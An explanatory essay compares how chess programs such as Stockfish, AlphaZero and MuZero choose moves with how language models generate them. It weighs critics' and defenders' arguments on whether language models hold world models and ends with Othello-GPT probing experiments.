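# Language models and game-playing programs: can a system without an explicit model of the world reason about it?

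## How a game program and a language model choose their next move

Chess programs and large language models can both play chess, but they choose their moves in very different ways. A chess program stores the position, works out which positions the legal moves lead to, scores them and picks the move with the best prospects. Claude Shannon and Alan Turing sketched this design around 1950, and a program of this kind beat the human world champion in 1997. A large language model, such as GPT or Gemini, is a neural network that continues text. Given the moves of a game so far, it writes the next move much as it would write the next word of a letter.

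Critics of language models argue that a system trained to predict text never evaluates any state of the world, and so cannot properly reason about it. Others reply that training may have produced the parts needed for such reasoning inside the network, without anybody programming them. Both sides often use the term "world models" for internal representations of states and of how they change, though they differ on how strictly to define it. Games are a convenient place to study this question because a game program's parts are known exactly. The program tracks the state, has a rule for how moves change it, evaluates states, and searches.

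### The parts of a game program

A state is a full description of a situation at one moment. In chess, it includes where the pieces are, whose turn it is, which side may still castle, how often the position has already occurred (a third occurrence is a draw) and how many moves have passed without a capture or pawn move. AlphaZero, the program that Silver, Hubert and colleagues introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), receives this information and the seven preceding positions as a stack of 119 eight-by-eight grids of numbers.

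The transition function takes the current state and an action and returns the next state. For chess, a short piece of code moves the piece to its new square, removes any captured piece, updates the castling rights, and passes the turn. The code is exact, and it works just as well in a position nobody has reached before.

An evaluation is a number that represents how good a state is for a player. Chess programs usually give it in centipawns, hundredths of the value of a pawn. The 2016 version of Stockfish, the leading open-source chess program, computed it as a weighted sum, $v = \phi(s)^\top w$, where $\phi(s)$ is a list of features of the position $s$ and $w$ is the list of their weights. People wrote the features, which included material, piece mobility, pawn structure and king safety, and tuned the weights partly by hand and partly automatically.

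Search means working through possible sequences of actions and comparing the states they lead to. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game programs, treats search and evaluation as one architecture. A program with a perfect evaluation would only need to look one move ahead, while one with unlimited search could follow every line to the end of the game and would need no evaluation except win, draw or loss. Real programs have neither, so they search as far as time allows and estimate the value of the positions they reach.

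In one of Plaat's examples, White can play move A or B, and Black has two replies to each. The program applies the transition function twice along every branch and scores the four resulting positions from White's side. Plaat gives three of the scores and leaves the last one open; we take it to be 9.

```
              White to move
             /             \
        after A           after B
     (Black to move)   (Black to move)
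        /      \          /      \
       3        6        2        9
```

White would like the 9, but Black picks the reply. The minimax rule therefore gives each position the maximum of the values below it if White is to move, and the minimum if Black is. Move A is worth min(3, 6) = 3 and move B is worth min(2, 9) = 2. The position at the top is worth max(3, 2) = 3, so the program plays A.

Alpha-beta search reaches the same answer with less work. It keeps two bounds as it searches the tree: alpha, the score White is already guaranteed, and beta, the highest score Black has to allow. Alpha starts at minus infinity and beta at plus infinity. After the program searches A, alpha is 3. It then searches B and finds the 2 first, so beta drops to 2 there. Black can now hold White to 2 or less after B, while A guarantees White 3. The last leaf can't change the choice, whatever its score, so the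 program skips it.

Alpha-beta saves more work as the search gets deeper. If every position has $w$ moves and the search goes $d$ moves deep, plain minimax scores $w^d$ leaves. Alpha-beta can score as few as $w^{\lceil d/2 \rceil} + w^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor} - 1$, which is 3 of the 4 leaves in the small tree above and 1,999 out of a million in a tree with ten moves per position and a depth of six. A program can therefore search roughly twice as deep in the same time, provided it examines good moves first. Had it started with B in the small tree, it would have scored all four leaves. Programs get a usable order by searching to depth one, then two, then three, and keeping the best moves from each round in a table for the next. According to Plaat, the first move that strong programs examine is the best one at more than 90% of positions in the tree.

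A search that stops at a fixed depth may end just after White's queen takes a pawn and just before Black takes the queen, so an evaluation at that point would be badly wrong. Stockfish therefore runs an extra search through the unresolved tactics and evaluates the position only once they are settled.

### AlphaZero's tree search

AlphaZero keeps the rules of the game but replaces most other parts of a traditional game program. A single neural network takes in the state of the game and produces a policy, which gives a probability for each possible move, and an evaluation $v$, which estimates the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The search builds a tree of positions and uses these outputs to decide which branches to explore more. Each simulation starts at the present position, follows a path down the tree, adds one new position at the bottom, has the network evaluate it,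 and passes the value back up the path.

The important step is how the walk picks a move at each position on the way down. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, print the rule with the constants that AlphaZero used for board games. It selects the move $a$ with the largest value of

$$q_a + C\,p_a\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n_a}$$

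Here $q_a$ is the average of the values returned by earlier simulations through that move, $p_a$ is the probability the policy gives it, and $n_a$ is the number of simulations that have tried it. The sum of these counts over all moves in the position is $n$. The factor $C$ is $1.25 + \log\left((n + 19{,}653)/19{,}652\right)$, which stays close to 1.25 unless the search is very long.

The rule adds an exploration term to each move's average value. Suppose a position has had 100 simulations, 80 through move A and 20 through move B, with average values (on a scale from 0 to 1) of 0.60 and 0.55 and policy probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The exploration term is 0.09 for A and 0.24 for B, giving totals of 0.69 and 0.79. The search tries B next, although its average is lower, because it has tried B much less often. If the averages stay the same, another 15 visits to B shrink its exploration term enough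 for A to lead again. A move to which the policy gives almost no probability may never get a visit, which saves time but can cause the search to miss a good move. After the last simulation, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits.

Any learned evaluation is sometimes wrong. Minimax always selects extreme values, so it carries the largest errors to the top of the tree. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging the evaluations instead lets the errors cancel. Their program lost none of 100 chess games against Stockfish at a minute per move, though it examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

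Nobody showed AlphaZero any human games. It started with random parameters and played 44 million games of chess against itself, adjusting the network after each batch to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^\top \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term moves $v$ towards $z$, the actual result of the game as determined by the rules. The second moves the network's policy $p$ towards $\pi$, the share of visits that the search gave to each move over 800 simulations. The third keeps the parameters $\theta$ small. Better policies and evaluations improve the search, which then supplies better targets for training.

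### Degrees of explicitness

People who contrast language models with programs that have "an explicit model" tend to be thinking of something like Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes Deep Blue as a complex handwritten evaluation combined with alpha-beta search. People wrote every part of such a program by hand, but later programs relied less and less on handwritten parts.

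In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network as an alternative to its handwritten evaluation. They trained the network on evaluations from moderately deep searches of millions of positions. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that in a test of 60,000 games, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. For a while users could choose between the two. The developers removed the handwritten evaluation in version 16.1 and introduced another new network in version 19. The rules of chess are still ordinary code, and the program still uses alpha-beta search. The Stockfish team says version 18 can search over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware.

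MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues built, also drops the coded transition function. AlphaZero uses the rules at three points in its search: to compute the next state, to exclude illegal moves, and to recognise that a game is over. MuZero uses learned functions instead. One turns the observed position into an internal state, a block of numbers. Another takes an internal state and a move and produces the next internal state, together with any immediate reward. A third computes a policy and an evaluation from an internal state. The search is nearly the same as AlphaZero's, except that it runs over these internal states.

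Training requires only that the program's internal states lead to good predictions. The program takes a stretch of a real game, applies its learned transition function to five of the moves played, and compares the predicted policy, evaluation and reward at every step with the recorded search results and outcomes. The states need not contain enough information to reconstruct the board, and the search can continue past checkmate because nothing in it marks the end of the game. The program still matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. In Go, the learned function also worked well in searches about a hundred times longer than those used in training. On Atari video games, extra search stopped helping after about 100 simulations, probably because the learned function was less accurate there.

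MuZero receives the true position and the list of legal moves before every real move, so an error in its learned transition function can spoil one search but cannot build up over a whole game.

| Program | State | Transition function | Evaluation | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, Stockfish before 2020 | coded | coded | handwritten | alpha-beta |
| Stockfish today | coded | coded | learned from engine scores | alpha-beta |
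| AlphaZero | coded | coded | learned from self-play | tree search with a learned policy |
| MuZero | learned internal code | learned | learned from self-play | tree search with a learned policy |

MuZero plays superhuman chess using an internal code that nobody designed and that contains no readable board. We therefore shouldn't rule out language models simply because their representations are learned and hard to read. But programmers still designed MuZero's overall structure, with one function for transitions, another for evaluation, and a search that calls them. The developers of a language model don't build in any of these parts.

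### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed list, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Text is split into tokens based on what is common in ordinary writing, which can work badly for chess. Bhaskar and colleagues found that the names of squares were split inconsistently, so they added special tokens for the 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece before training a language model on the game.

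From the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. Its first and longest phase of training, next-token prediction, consists in making those probabilities fit existing text. At each place in the text the loss is

$$-\log p(\text{actual next token} \mid \text{tokens before it})$$

and the training adjusts the parameters to lower the average. Suppose the text is a chess game that begins 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3, and Black's next move on record is Nc6. (Treat the move as one token to keep things simple.) If the network gave Nc6 a probability of 0.6, the loss is 0.51. If it gave 0.01, the loss is 4.6, and the correction is correspondingly larger. The same holds when the move on record is a blunder: the network loses less if it gave the blunder a high probability.

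This loss has the same form as the middle term in AlphaZero's, $-\pi^\top \log p$. Both push a network's probabilities towards a target. AlphaZero's target is the outcome of a search over the real consequences of moves, while the language model's target is the text somebody wrote. The language model's loss also has no counterpart to $(z - v)^2$, the term that ties AlphaZero's evaluation to results. The language model may still learn something like an evaluation, because that would help it predict the text, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

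To produce text, a program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the network again. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how random the draw is. The program raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. At $T = 0.5$, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at very low temperatures the most probable token is almost always chosen. AlphaZero sets the probability of illegal moves to zero, but ordinary text generation has no such filter, so a language model can output an illegal move, such as one for a bishop captured ten moves earlier.

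Each run through the network takes a fixed number of computing steps, however hard the position. A language model can do more computation by writing intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Each token it writes becomes input for the next, so the model can list the pieces, try a move, write down the likely reply and go back to another candidate. The text can look very like search, but the transition function, if the model uses one at all, must be in the network, because no outside code checks that the position the model describes is the one the move produces.

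Developers of today's models do not stop at prediction. They go on to train the network with example dialogues and people's judgements of its answers, so that it follows instructions. Then comes reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a piece of code that must pass tests. The model writes several attempts at the same problem and correct ones earn a reward. In the simplest version, the training changes the parameters in the direction

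$$(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\text{attempt} \mid \text{problem})$$

where $R$ is the reward for the attempt and $b$ is the average reward. Attempts that did better than average become more probable, chain of thought included, and worse ones less so.

At this stage a language model also learns from results, much as AlphaZero learns from $z$, so it is no longer trained only to imitate text. But AlphaZero learned from the results of 44 million games of chess, the game it was going to play, while a language model learns from the results of whatever tasks its developers picked, which may not include chess.

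### General-purpose models and game-record models

Research on chess and language models covers two kinds of network, and a finding about one may not hold for the other. One kind is the general-purpose language model, which has gone through all the training just described. Its training text is of every kind, including chess books, rules, annotated games and forum arguments about openings, so it is hard to tell where a good move came from.

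A game-record model is a network of the same type trained only on sequences of moves, without the word "bishop" or a diagram of a board. Researchers build these models as controlled experiments. Because they know everything in the training data, they can conclude that any representation of the board inside the model came from predicting moves. Bhaskar and colleagues, describing earlier work, write that models trained by next-token prediction on chess data can become quite strong, while adapting general-purpose models to chess proved much harder. Good play by a game-record model therefore shows what next-token prediction can produce under favourable conditions, but not that it has produced the same thing in GPT or Gemini.

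Chess networks such as Leela use the same family of architecture but are not language models in either sense. Leela reads the board directly, with one input per square, and plays at a near-superhuman level without search.

### Elo ratings

Comparisons of playing strength nearly always come as Elo ratings. The Elo system gives each player a number, and the difference between two numbers predicts the expected score, with a win counting 1 and a draw ½:

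$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A player is expected to score an average of 0.5 points per game against an equally rated opponent, 0.76 with a lead of 200 rating points and 0.91 with a lead of 400. A score can also be converted into a rating lead. In Stockfish's test of its new network, the wins and half the draws add up to 63% of the available points, which corresponds to a lead of 93 rating points.

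The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 300 points to everybody on a chess site would leave every prediction unchanged. The level of the numbers depends on where a given group of players started and whom they have played since. Organisations also use different systems, so a rating of 2000 on Lichess does not mean the same thing as a rating of 2000 from FIDE, the international chess federation. Lichess' *Chess rating systems* lists Elo for FIDE and two of its successors, Glicko-1 for Chess.com and Glicko-2 for Lichess, and warns against comparing their ratings directly.

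Language models are also harder to rate because they mostly have no regular opponents, so researchers have them play a set of chess programs and calculate a rating from the results. Bhaskar and colleagues did this for their own chess-and-language model and several general-purpose ones, using the known strength of Leela networks to tie the scale to Lichess ratings. Their model was rated 2697 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2201, a gap of 496 points, which gives their model an expected score of about 95% against Gemini. Each rating is based on only 32 games because games with the largest models often cost more than $15 each. For a player who faces evenly matched opponents and draws few games, the standard error after 32 games is around 60 points, which is small enough to establish a gap of 496 points but not one of 50.

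## The argument that predicting text gives no evaluation of the world

One term in AlphaZero's loss ties its evaluation to the results of games, and a language model's loss has no such term. Critics of language models build on this difference. Each critic stresses a different part of the argument, but put together it runs like this:

1. To make good decisions, a system has to represent the present state, know which states its possible actions lead to, and evaluate those states.
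2. Game programs do this.
3. Language models learn by predicting text. The text is about states of the world, but the model never meets the states themselves or the consequences of its own actions.
4. A system that learns this way learns what people say, not what is the case or what will follow from an action.
5. So a language model has no evaluation of the world on which to base a decision.

Nobody disputes that game programs work this way, but the other premises are at least partly empirical. Good decisions may not always require evaluating states, because Leela's network picks near-superhuman moves directly from the position, without searching the states they lead to. The description of training fits next-token prediction, but developers now train their models afterward on tasks with checkable results. The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which is about what a network has learned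 by the end of training, and knowing the training objective isn't enough to establish that.

### Losing track of the board

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues from the mistakes that trained models make. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, he defines a world model as a persistent, stable and updatable internal representation of some set of things. A database of people and their addresses is one, and so is a video game's record of where every character stands. Turing's chess program had one because it updated its board after every move, as Stockfish does. Marcus points out that nobody can find the place where a language model stores all its information about a given person, or the procedure that updates that information.

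Chess is Marcus's main example, since its rules are stable and surely in every large model's training text. A model can play 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5 from memory because thousands of web pages contain those moves. Memory is of little use by the middle of the game, and Marcus reports that models then play worse and start to make illegal moves. ChatGPT correctly told him that a queen cannot jump over a knight, but in a game a reader sent him, it jumped its queen over a knight. OpenAI's o3 tried to capture with a pawn that was shielding its own king from check. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got o3 to play an illegal move after only four moves. These were 2025 models, and the rating of 2201 that Bhaskar and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro indicates that newer ones play much better.

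An illegal move doesn't show that a language model has no picture of the board, because the picture may be wrong or the model may have failed to use it. Human beginners also make illegal moves, even though they have some idea of where the pieces are. The lack of a readable data structure doesn't prove much either, since MuZero plans with a learned model of the game that contains no readable board.

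An explicit state is still worth having. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) distinguishes two errors that are both called hallucination: contradicting oneself and getting the facts wrong. A program with an explicit state can avoid contradicting itself by checking its outputs against that state, but it can still get the facts wrong. For example, if someone sets up the pieces incorrectly, Stockfish will play legal and excellent moves for the wrong position.

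Marcus' examples don't explain why training should fail to produce a representation of the board. In *LLMs aren't world models*, the programmer Yossi Kreinin (2025) says he thinks we should expect this failure, because knowing where the pieces are would help a model predict chess text "very marginally, if at all". He describes playing weak moves on purpose so that the model couldn't rely on familiar openings. Around move 10, it tried to move a knight that wasn't there. When he tried again in August 2025, the model lost track of the board by move 9.

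The loss function offers a rough check on this. Suppose a model that doesn't track the board puts 20% of its probability on illegal moves. If it tracked the pieces, it could spread that 20% over the legal moves, which would lower its loss by $-\log 0.8$, or 0.22 per move, again treating each move as one token. This is a large gain for a game-record model, which is trained only on moves. But if chess moves make up one in 100,000 tokens of a general-purpose model's training text, the average gain is about 0.000002 per token, and almost anything else the model might learn would lower the loss more. Kreinin's argument is therefore weak for game-record models and plausible for general-purpose ones. It isn't conclusive even for those, because a very large network can learn rare patterns after it has learned the common ones.

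Kreinin accepts that language models learn something about the world. Their representations of words capture gender well enough that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". But he claims that they learn a world model only by accident, and that there is no theory or evidence for when to rely on this happening. He predicts that language models will never handle large code bases on their own. In one of his examples from outside chess, he asked a model for the formula that the image editor Krita uses to blend a partly transparent layer with the one beneath it, and the model replied that the normal mode uses no formula. He accepts that a better prompt would have produced the right explanation, but thinks this only shows that the model can put the right words after the right question. On that view, it's hard to see what answer from a model could count against him, and he says he doesn't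 know how to measure how much of the world a model has learned.

### Predicting people and predicting events

Richard Sutton won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, he argues that a world model predicts what will happen, while a language model predicts what a person would say. This objection would apply even to a language model that never made an illegal move.

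The agent Sutton describes has much the same parts as a game program: a policy, an evaluation (he calls it a value function), a perception component that works out the current state, and a transition model. In chess, capturing a piece raises the evaluation, and that rise immediately reinforces the move that led to the capture, before the game is over.

Learning from predictions requires something to check them against. An agent that predicts the effect of its action can soon compare the prediction with what happens. Sutton argues that a language model gets no such feedback on whether what it said in a conversation was right, because predicting text comes with no goal that would make one answer right and another wrong.

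Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, objected that one can ask a model what the user will say next, and that next-token prediction already consists of predicting and then updating on the surprise. Sutton answered that a model doesn't change when the user's reply differs from its prediction, so it never really expected anything. He added that the next token is the model's own action, not the world's response to it.

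Neither answer works well for chess. A chess program's rules and network weights also stay the same when an opponent makes a move it didn't predict, so a system can have a world model without learning during play. As for the second answer, half the moves in a game record are replies, so a network trained on such records learns to predict both White's moves and Black's. When it later plays White, it has had as much practice predicting Black's replies as White's moves. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) makes the more general point that next-token prediction can train one network to predict both actions and their consequences, though further training on records of interaction improves the predictions of consequences.

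The difference between what people say and what happens also varies by case. In a blog post about Sutton's view, Yuan Xue considers asking a language model what happens if you touch a boiling pot. The predicted answer is that you will burn your skin. People have described this often and accurately, so a good prediction of what they would say is also a good prediction of the event. The two predictions differ where people are mistaken or have written nothing. Most positions in the middle of a chess game are new, so they test Sutton's claim better than the boiling pot does.

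Patel also brought up the language models that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is different from the physical world, where the consequences of actions have to be learned from experience. In mathematics, he said, a model can have the goal of finding a proof, and working out the consequences of assumptions is computation, much like ordinary planning. Chess is like mathematics in this respect, since the rules determine what every move does.

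### LeCun's proposed architecture

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, has described in most detail what he would build instead. The system in LeCun (2022), *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, has a perception module that turns observations into an internal state $s[0]$. An actor proposes a sequence of actions $a[0], a[1], \ldots$, and a learned world model predicts the state that would follow each of them:

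$$s[t+1] = \mathrm{Pred}(s[t], a[t])$$

A cost module then gives every predicted state a number, with lower numbers being better:

$$C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)$$

The designers fix the intrinsic cost $IC$, which measures immediate discomfort, such as a robot's low battery. The other part, $TC$, is a trained critic that estimates future intrinsic cost. The actor adjusts its proposed actions to reduce the total cost over the sequence, carries out the first action, observes what happens and plans again. Engineers have long used this method, called model-predictive control, to control machines, but usually with a hand-written model and cost function.

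To train the critic, the system looks up an earlier state $s_\tau$ in its memory together with the intrinsic cost it recorded some time $\delta$ later. In the simplest version, training reduces

$$\lVert IC(s_{\tau+\delta}) - TC(s_\tau)\rVert^2$$

which does the same job as $(z - v)^2$ in AlphaZero. It compares an estimate with what actually followed.

The design is much like MuZero's, but LeCun wants the world model to learn mostly by observation, as infants do, because trial and error in the real world is slow and dangerous. He also wants the planner to use gradients where it can, for example to calculate directly whether braking slightly harder would lower the cost. For discrete choices such as chess moves, he suggests tree search and similar methods.

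In LeCun's design, the system plans only some of its actions. In Mode-2, it plans as described above. In Mode-1, a policy chooses an action directly from the state. The policy can learn to do this by copying plans made in Mode-2, much as AlphaZero's policy learns from its search. So the system can act well without evaluating anything when it chooses, if it has learned from the results of earlier evaluations. One can fairly ask whether human writing contains enough of those results for a language model to do the same.

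Dawid and LeCun (2023) explain in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* why LeCun wouldn't simply apply next-token prediction to video. A language model can give a probability to every word in a dictionary, but nobody can do this for every possible next frame of a film. Networks that predict a single frame tend to produce a blurry average of the possibilities. LeCun's world model therefore predicts an abstract summary of the next state and omits details that don't matter for the task. Dawid and LeCun also write that language models have "no understanding of reality", partly because everything they know comes from written sources, which can't describe every experiment a person or animal might carry out.

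The 2022 paper is a proposal, and LeCun expected the work to take many years. He left open how the system would learn to divide a complex task into subgoals. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints from his circle in late May supported his choice of what to predict, but that current models of this kind remain brittle. On 29 October 2026 LeCun and Randall Balestriero posted a new study. According to *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026), they claim that a small model with good training data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. If that holds up, size alone doesn't produce a good picture of the world, though the larger model could still have a usable one.

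LeCun has remained critical of language models, though he credits them with doing well at programming and mathematics. In March 2026 he said that they were becoming really good at writing code but that this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all" (*Wired*, quoted in The News, *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*). Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that in July he still considered them a dead end. In Seoul on 12 October he said that predicting text works very well for programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but that most information in the real world is much harder to predict. He added that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, yet there is still no car that can drive itself everywhere. Phoenix (凤凰网, 2026), in *"Godfather of AI" Yann LeCun: next-generation AI must understand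 the real world*, relays the Seoul remarks from *The Korea Herald*.

The critics therefore disagree about what chess can show. Marcus and Kreinin treat it as an easy case that language models fail. Sutton and LeCun think the hard cases are in the physical world, and chess is closer to the mathematics and code that they accept language models can handle. A language model that played flawless chess would remove Marcus' best example without affecting LeCun's main claim.

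### What good prediction would require

The usual reply is that predicting text well requires a model of whatever produced it. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a transcript in which a student asks a physics professor a question and the professor thinks in silence before answering. To predict a new answer correctly, a model has to predict how the professor understood the question, what the professor knows about physics and how that knowledge applies. A model that could do this reliably would have to reason about physics at least as well as the professor. Similarly, a model that gave high probability to a grandmaster's moves in new positions would have to be good at finding such moves.

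Some text also contains outcomes. Records of chess games normally end with the result, so a network that predicts the result from the moves is estimating who will win, which is an evaluation even though the loss has no separate term for it. But the result is one token at the end of a long game, and predicting the other tokens means predicting what the players did, including their mistakes.

The example of the professor shows that a model of the world would help with prediction, but not that training produces one. Real models predict imperfectly, and they can improve their predictions in ways that are easier to learn. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Mitchell describes a network that learned to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. It did well on photographs like those in its training set, partly because the malignant lesions more often had a ruler next to them. A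 model of skin disease would also have helped the network, but it was easier to learn to detect the ruler.

Scott Alexander objects to inferring how a language model works from the task it was trained on. In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, he points out that evolution selected human beings for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a mathematics problem isn't thinking about either. Many neuroscientists also believe that the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input, but nobody concludes from this that people only predict sensations and don't really think.

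Alexander supports this with research at Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The network tracks how many characters are in the current line, although the number never appears in the text. It represents the count as a position along a spiral in a six-dimensional space and, roughly, compares numbers by rotating such spirals. Training on next-token prediction thus produced a mechanism that keeps a count and uses it. But the count is a fact about the text itself, and a much simpler one than the positions of 32 chess pieces.

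If the training task doesn't determine the mechanism, it neither guarantees a world model nor rules one out. Alexander says only that the inside of a language model "probably" looks like a world model. Some critics mistakenly conclude from the training objective that there can't be one, inferring what the network computes from how it learned without examining the network itself. Marcus offers evidence that language models make errors, but different mechanisms can produce the same error.

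### Training on results

Kelsey Piper questions the premise that language models learn only from text. In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026), she prompts GPT-2, an early model trained only on next-token prediction, with "who was the president in 1880". It continues with an invented story about a president who resigned and was later elected to Congress. Today's assistants answer the question because they were trained further after next-token prediction, and Piper credits almost all of their intelligent behaviour to these later stages.

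A reader replied under her article that the later training merely shifts the model's probabilities, and that almost all the information was already in the network. The second point may be right, but the first is no objection, because AlphaZero's policy training also only shifts the probabilities of moves, and it turned a random network into a superhuman player. The direction of the shift is what matters. Rewarding answers that people like teaches a model more about people, which is close to Sutton's complaint, whereas a reward for a program that passes its tests or for a won game depends on what actually happened.

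Training on results can also leave a system with shortcuts. Mitchell describes a network that learned the Atari game Breakout by playing it and seeing the consequences of its actions, not by imitating text. It looked highly skilled, but its performance collapsed when researchers moved the paddle up or down by a few pixels. It had apparently learned patterns of pixels rather than anything like a paddle and a ball. Piper's reply therefore removes one reason to think that language models lack a world model, but gives little reason to think that they have one.

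### What counts as a world model

Whether language models have a world model also depends on what people mean by "world model". Mitchell writes that the term has no single agreed definition. The mental models that she considers important for human understanding are compressed, capture causes, and let people simulate what would happen. A commentator in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* also objects to Sutton's terms, which seem to the commentator to match neither their definitions nor common usage.

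She also describes a scale by Jacob Andreas of MIT, which ranks models by the questions they can be used to answer. For the solar system, a look-up table gives only stored answers. A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving parts, shows where the planets will be tomorrow. A simulator can work out how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were 5% heavier. The equivalents in chess might be a book of memorised openings, a diagram of the current position, a board on which the pieces move according to the rules, and a program that can also work out what would happen if bishops could move only one square at a time.

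Mitchell placed most of the evidence about language models in the middle of this scale. The models' knowledge of where places are resembles a map, and their ability to follow who does what in a story resembles an orrery. She knew of little evidence that they contain detailed causal simulators.

In reinforcement learning, and in Sutton's usage, a world model is a learned transition function. Marcus mentions this definition in a footnote and doubts that such functions will be enough for general intelligence. He also notes that the definition might cover any model if "state" is read broadly enough.

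Dubois (2026) takes the broad reading in *From Tokens to States*, defining the state as all the text so far and the action as the choice of the next token. The transition function then just adds that token to the end of the text. By this definition every language model has a world model, but the world is a string of text, and the function would add an illegal chess move just as it would a legal one.

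| Definition of a world model | Stockfish | MuZero | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus: a stable, updatable record of particular things | yes | doubtful, as nobody can read the pieces from its state | no, judging by its errors |
| Sutton: a prediction of what follows an action | yes | yes | no in his view, but open to testing |
| Mitchell: a compressed simulation that captures causes | yes, for standard chess | partly | little evidence of detailed ones |
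| Dubois: any set of states and actions with a transition function | yes | yes | yes, but only of text |

Dubois also makes the more substantial claim that LeCun confuses a language model's interface with its representation. He says the network takes in and puts out tokens, but its information about the state of the world is in its internal activations. Researchers can check whether this is true of a particular network by examining its activations. Dubois relies mainly on networks that learned Othello and chess only from lists of moves.

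## Whether a model trained on moves keeps track of the board

The networks that Dubois relies on mostly learned Othello, a board game with simpler rules than chess. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A record of the game lists only the squares where players put new discs, such as E3, D3, C5. It leaves out which discs changed colour and who holds each square, but the legal moves depend on this information. Researchers can therefore test whether a network trained only on such records works out what is on the board.

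### Reading and editing one square

Othello starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Suppose Black plays E3, which turns E4 black, and White replies D3, which turns D4 white. Black can then play on any square from C2 to C6.

A game-record model receives two tokens, E3 and D3. Each layer of the network turns them into activations, which are lists of numbers, and passes these to the next layer. A probe for square D4 takes the list $x$ that one layer produced for the latest move and computes

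$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx)$$

If $x$ has 512 numbers, $W$ is a table of 3 × 512 weights, so $Wx$ consists of three scores: one for "mine" (the disc belongs to the player to move), one for "yours" (it belongs to the opponent) and one for "empty". Softmax turns these scores into probabilities. For example, scores of −1, 3 and 0 become 1.7%, 93.6% and 4.7%, so the probe's answer would be "yours", which is correct because D4 is white and Black is to move. To train the probe, researchers run many games through the network, compute the true content of D4 with an ordinary program, and adjust $W$, but not the network, until the probe's answers match.

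An intervention changes the activations. In the simplest kind, the researchers add a multiple of the probe's weights for "mine",

$$x' = x + \alpha\,w_{\text{mine}}$$

and let the remaining layers run as usual. If D4 really were black, Black would have different legal moves, marked here with asterisks:

```
      before the edit            after the edit
        C  D  E                    C  D  E
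    2   *  .  .                2   *  *  .
    3   *  W  B                3   *  W  B
    4   *  W  B                4   .  B  B
    5   *  W  B                5   *  W  B
    6   *  .  .                6   *  *  .
```

Playing at C4 no longer traps anything, while playing at D2 or D6 now traps a white disc against D4. If the network uses its information about D4 to find legal moves, the edit should lower the probability of C4 and raise those of D2 and D6. No legal game reaches the edited position, because White always has at least three discs after two moves and here has two. The network therefore can't have memorised the new list of legal moves from a game.

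A successful probe alone shows only that the activations contain enough information to work out what is on D4. That information might be just the list of moves, in which case a powerful probe could work out the answer itself by replaying the game. Researchers guard against this by keeping probes simple and by training the same kind of probe on a network with random weights for comparison.

The network may also contain information that it doesn't use. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) found that even a one-layer Othello network encodes the board in a way that a simple probe can read, but that only deeper networks use this information to predict moves. Researchers can distinguish these cases by intervening on the network, but not by probing it.

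### Othello-GPT

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) introduced Othello-GPT, the network that most later studies examine. It has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square that players can fill. Its input doesn't show how the squares are arranged, so it would have to learn even that C4 is next to C5.

Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on championship games, of which they had about 140,000. The move with the highest probability was illegal in 0.01% of positions for the version trained on random games, 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, they also trained a network without any game that began with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on sequences it had never seen was 0.02%.

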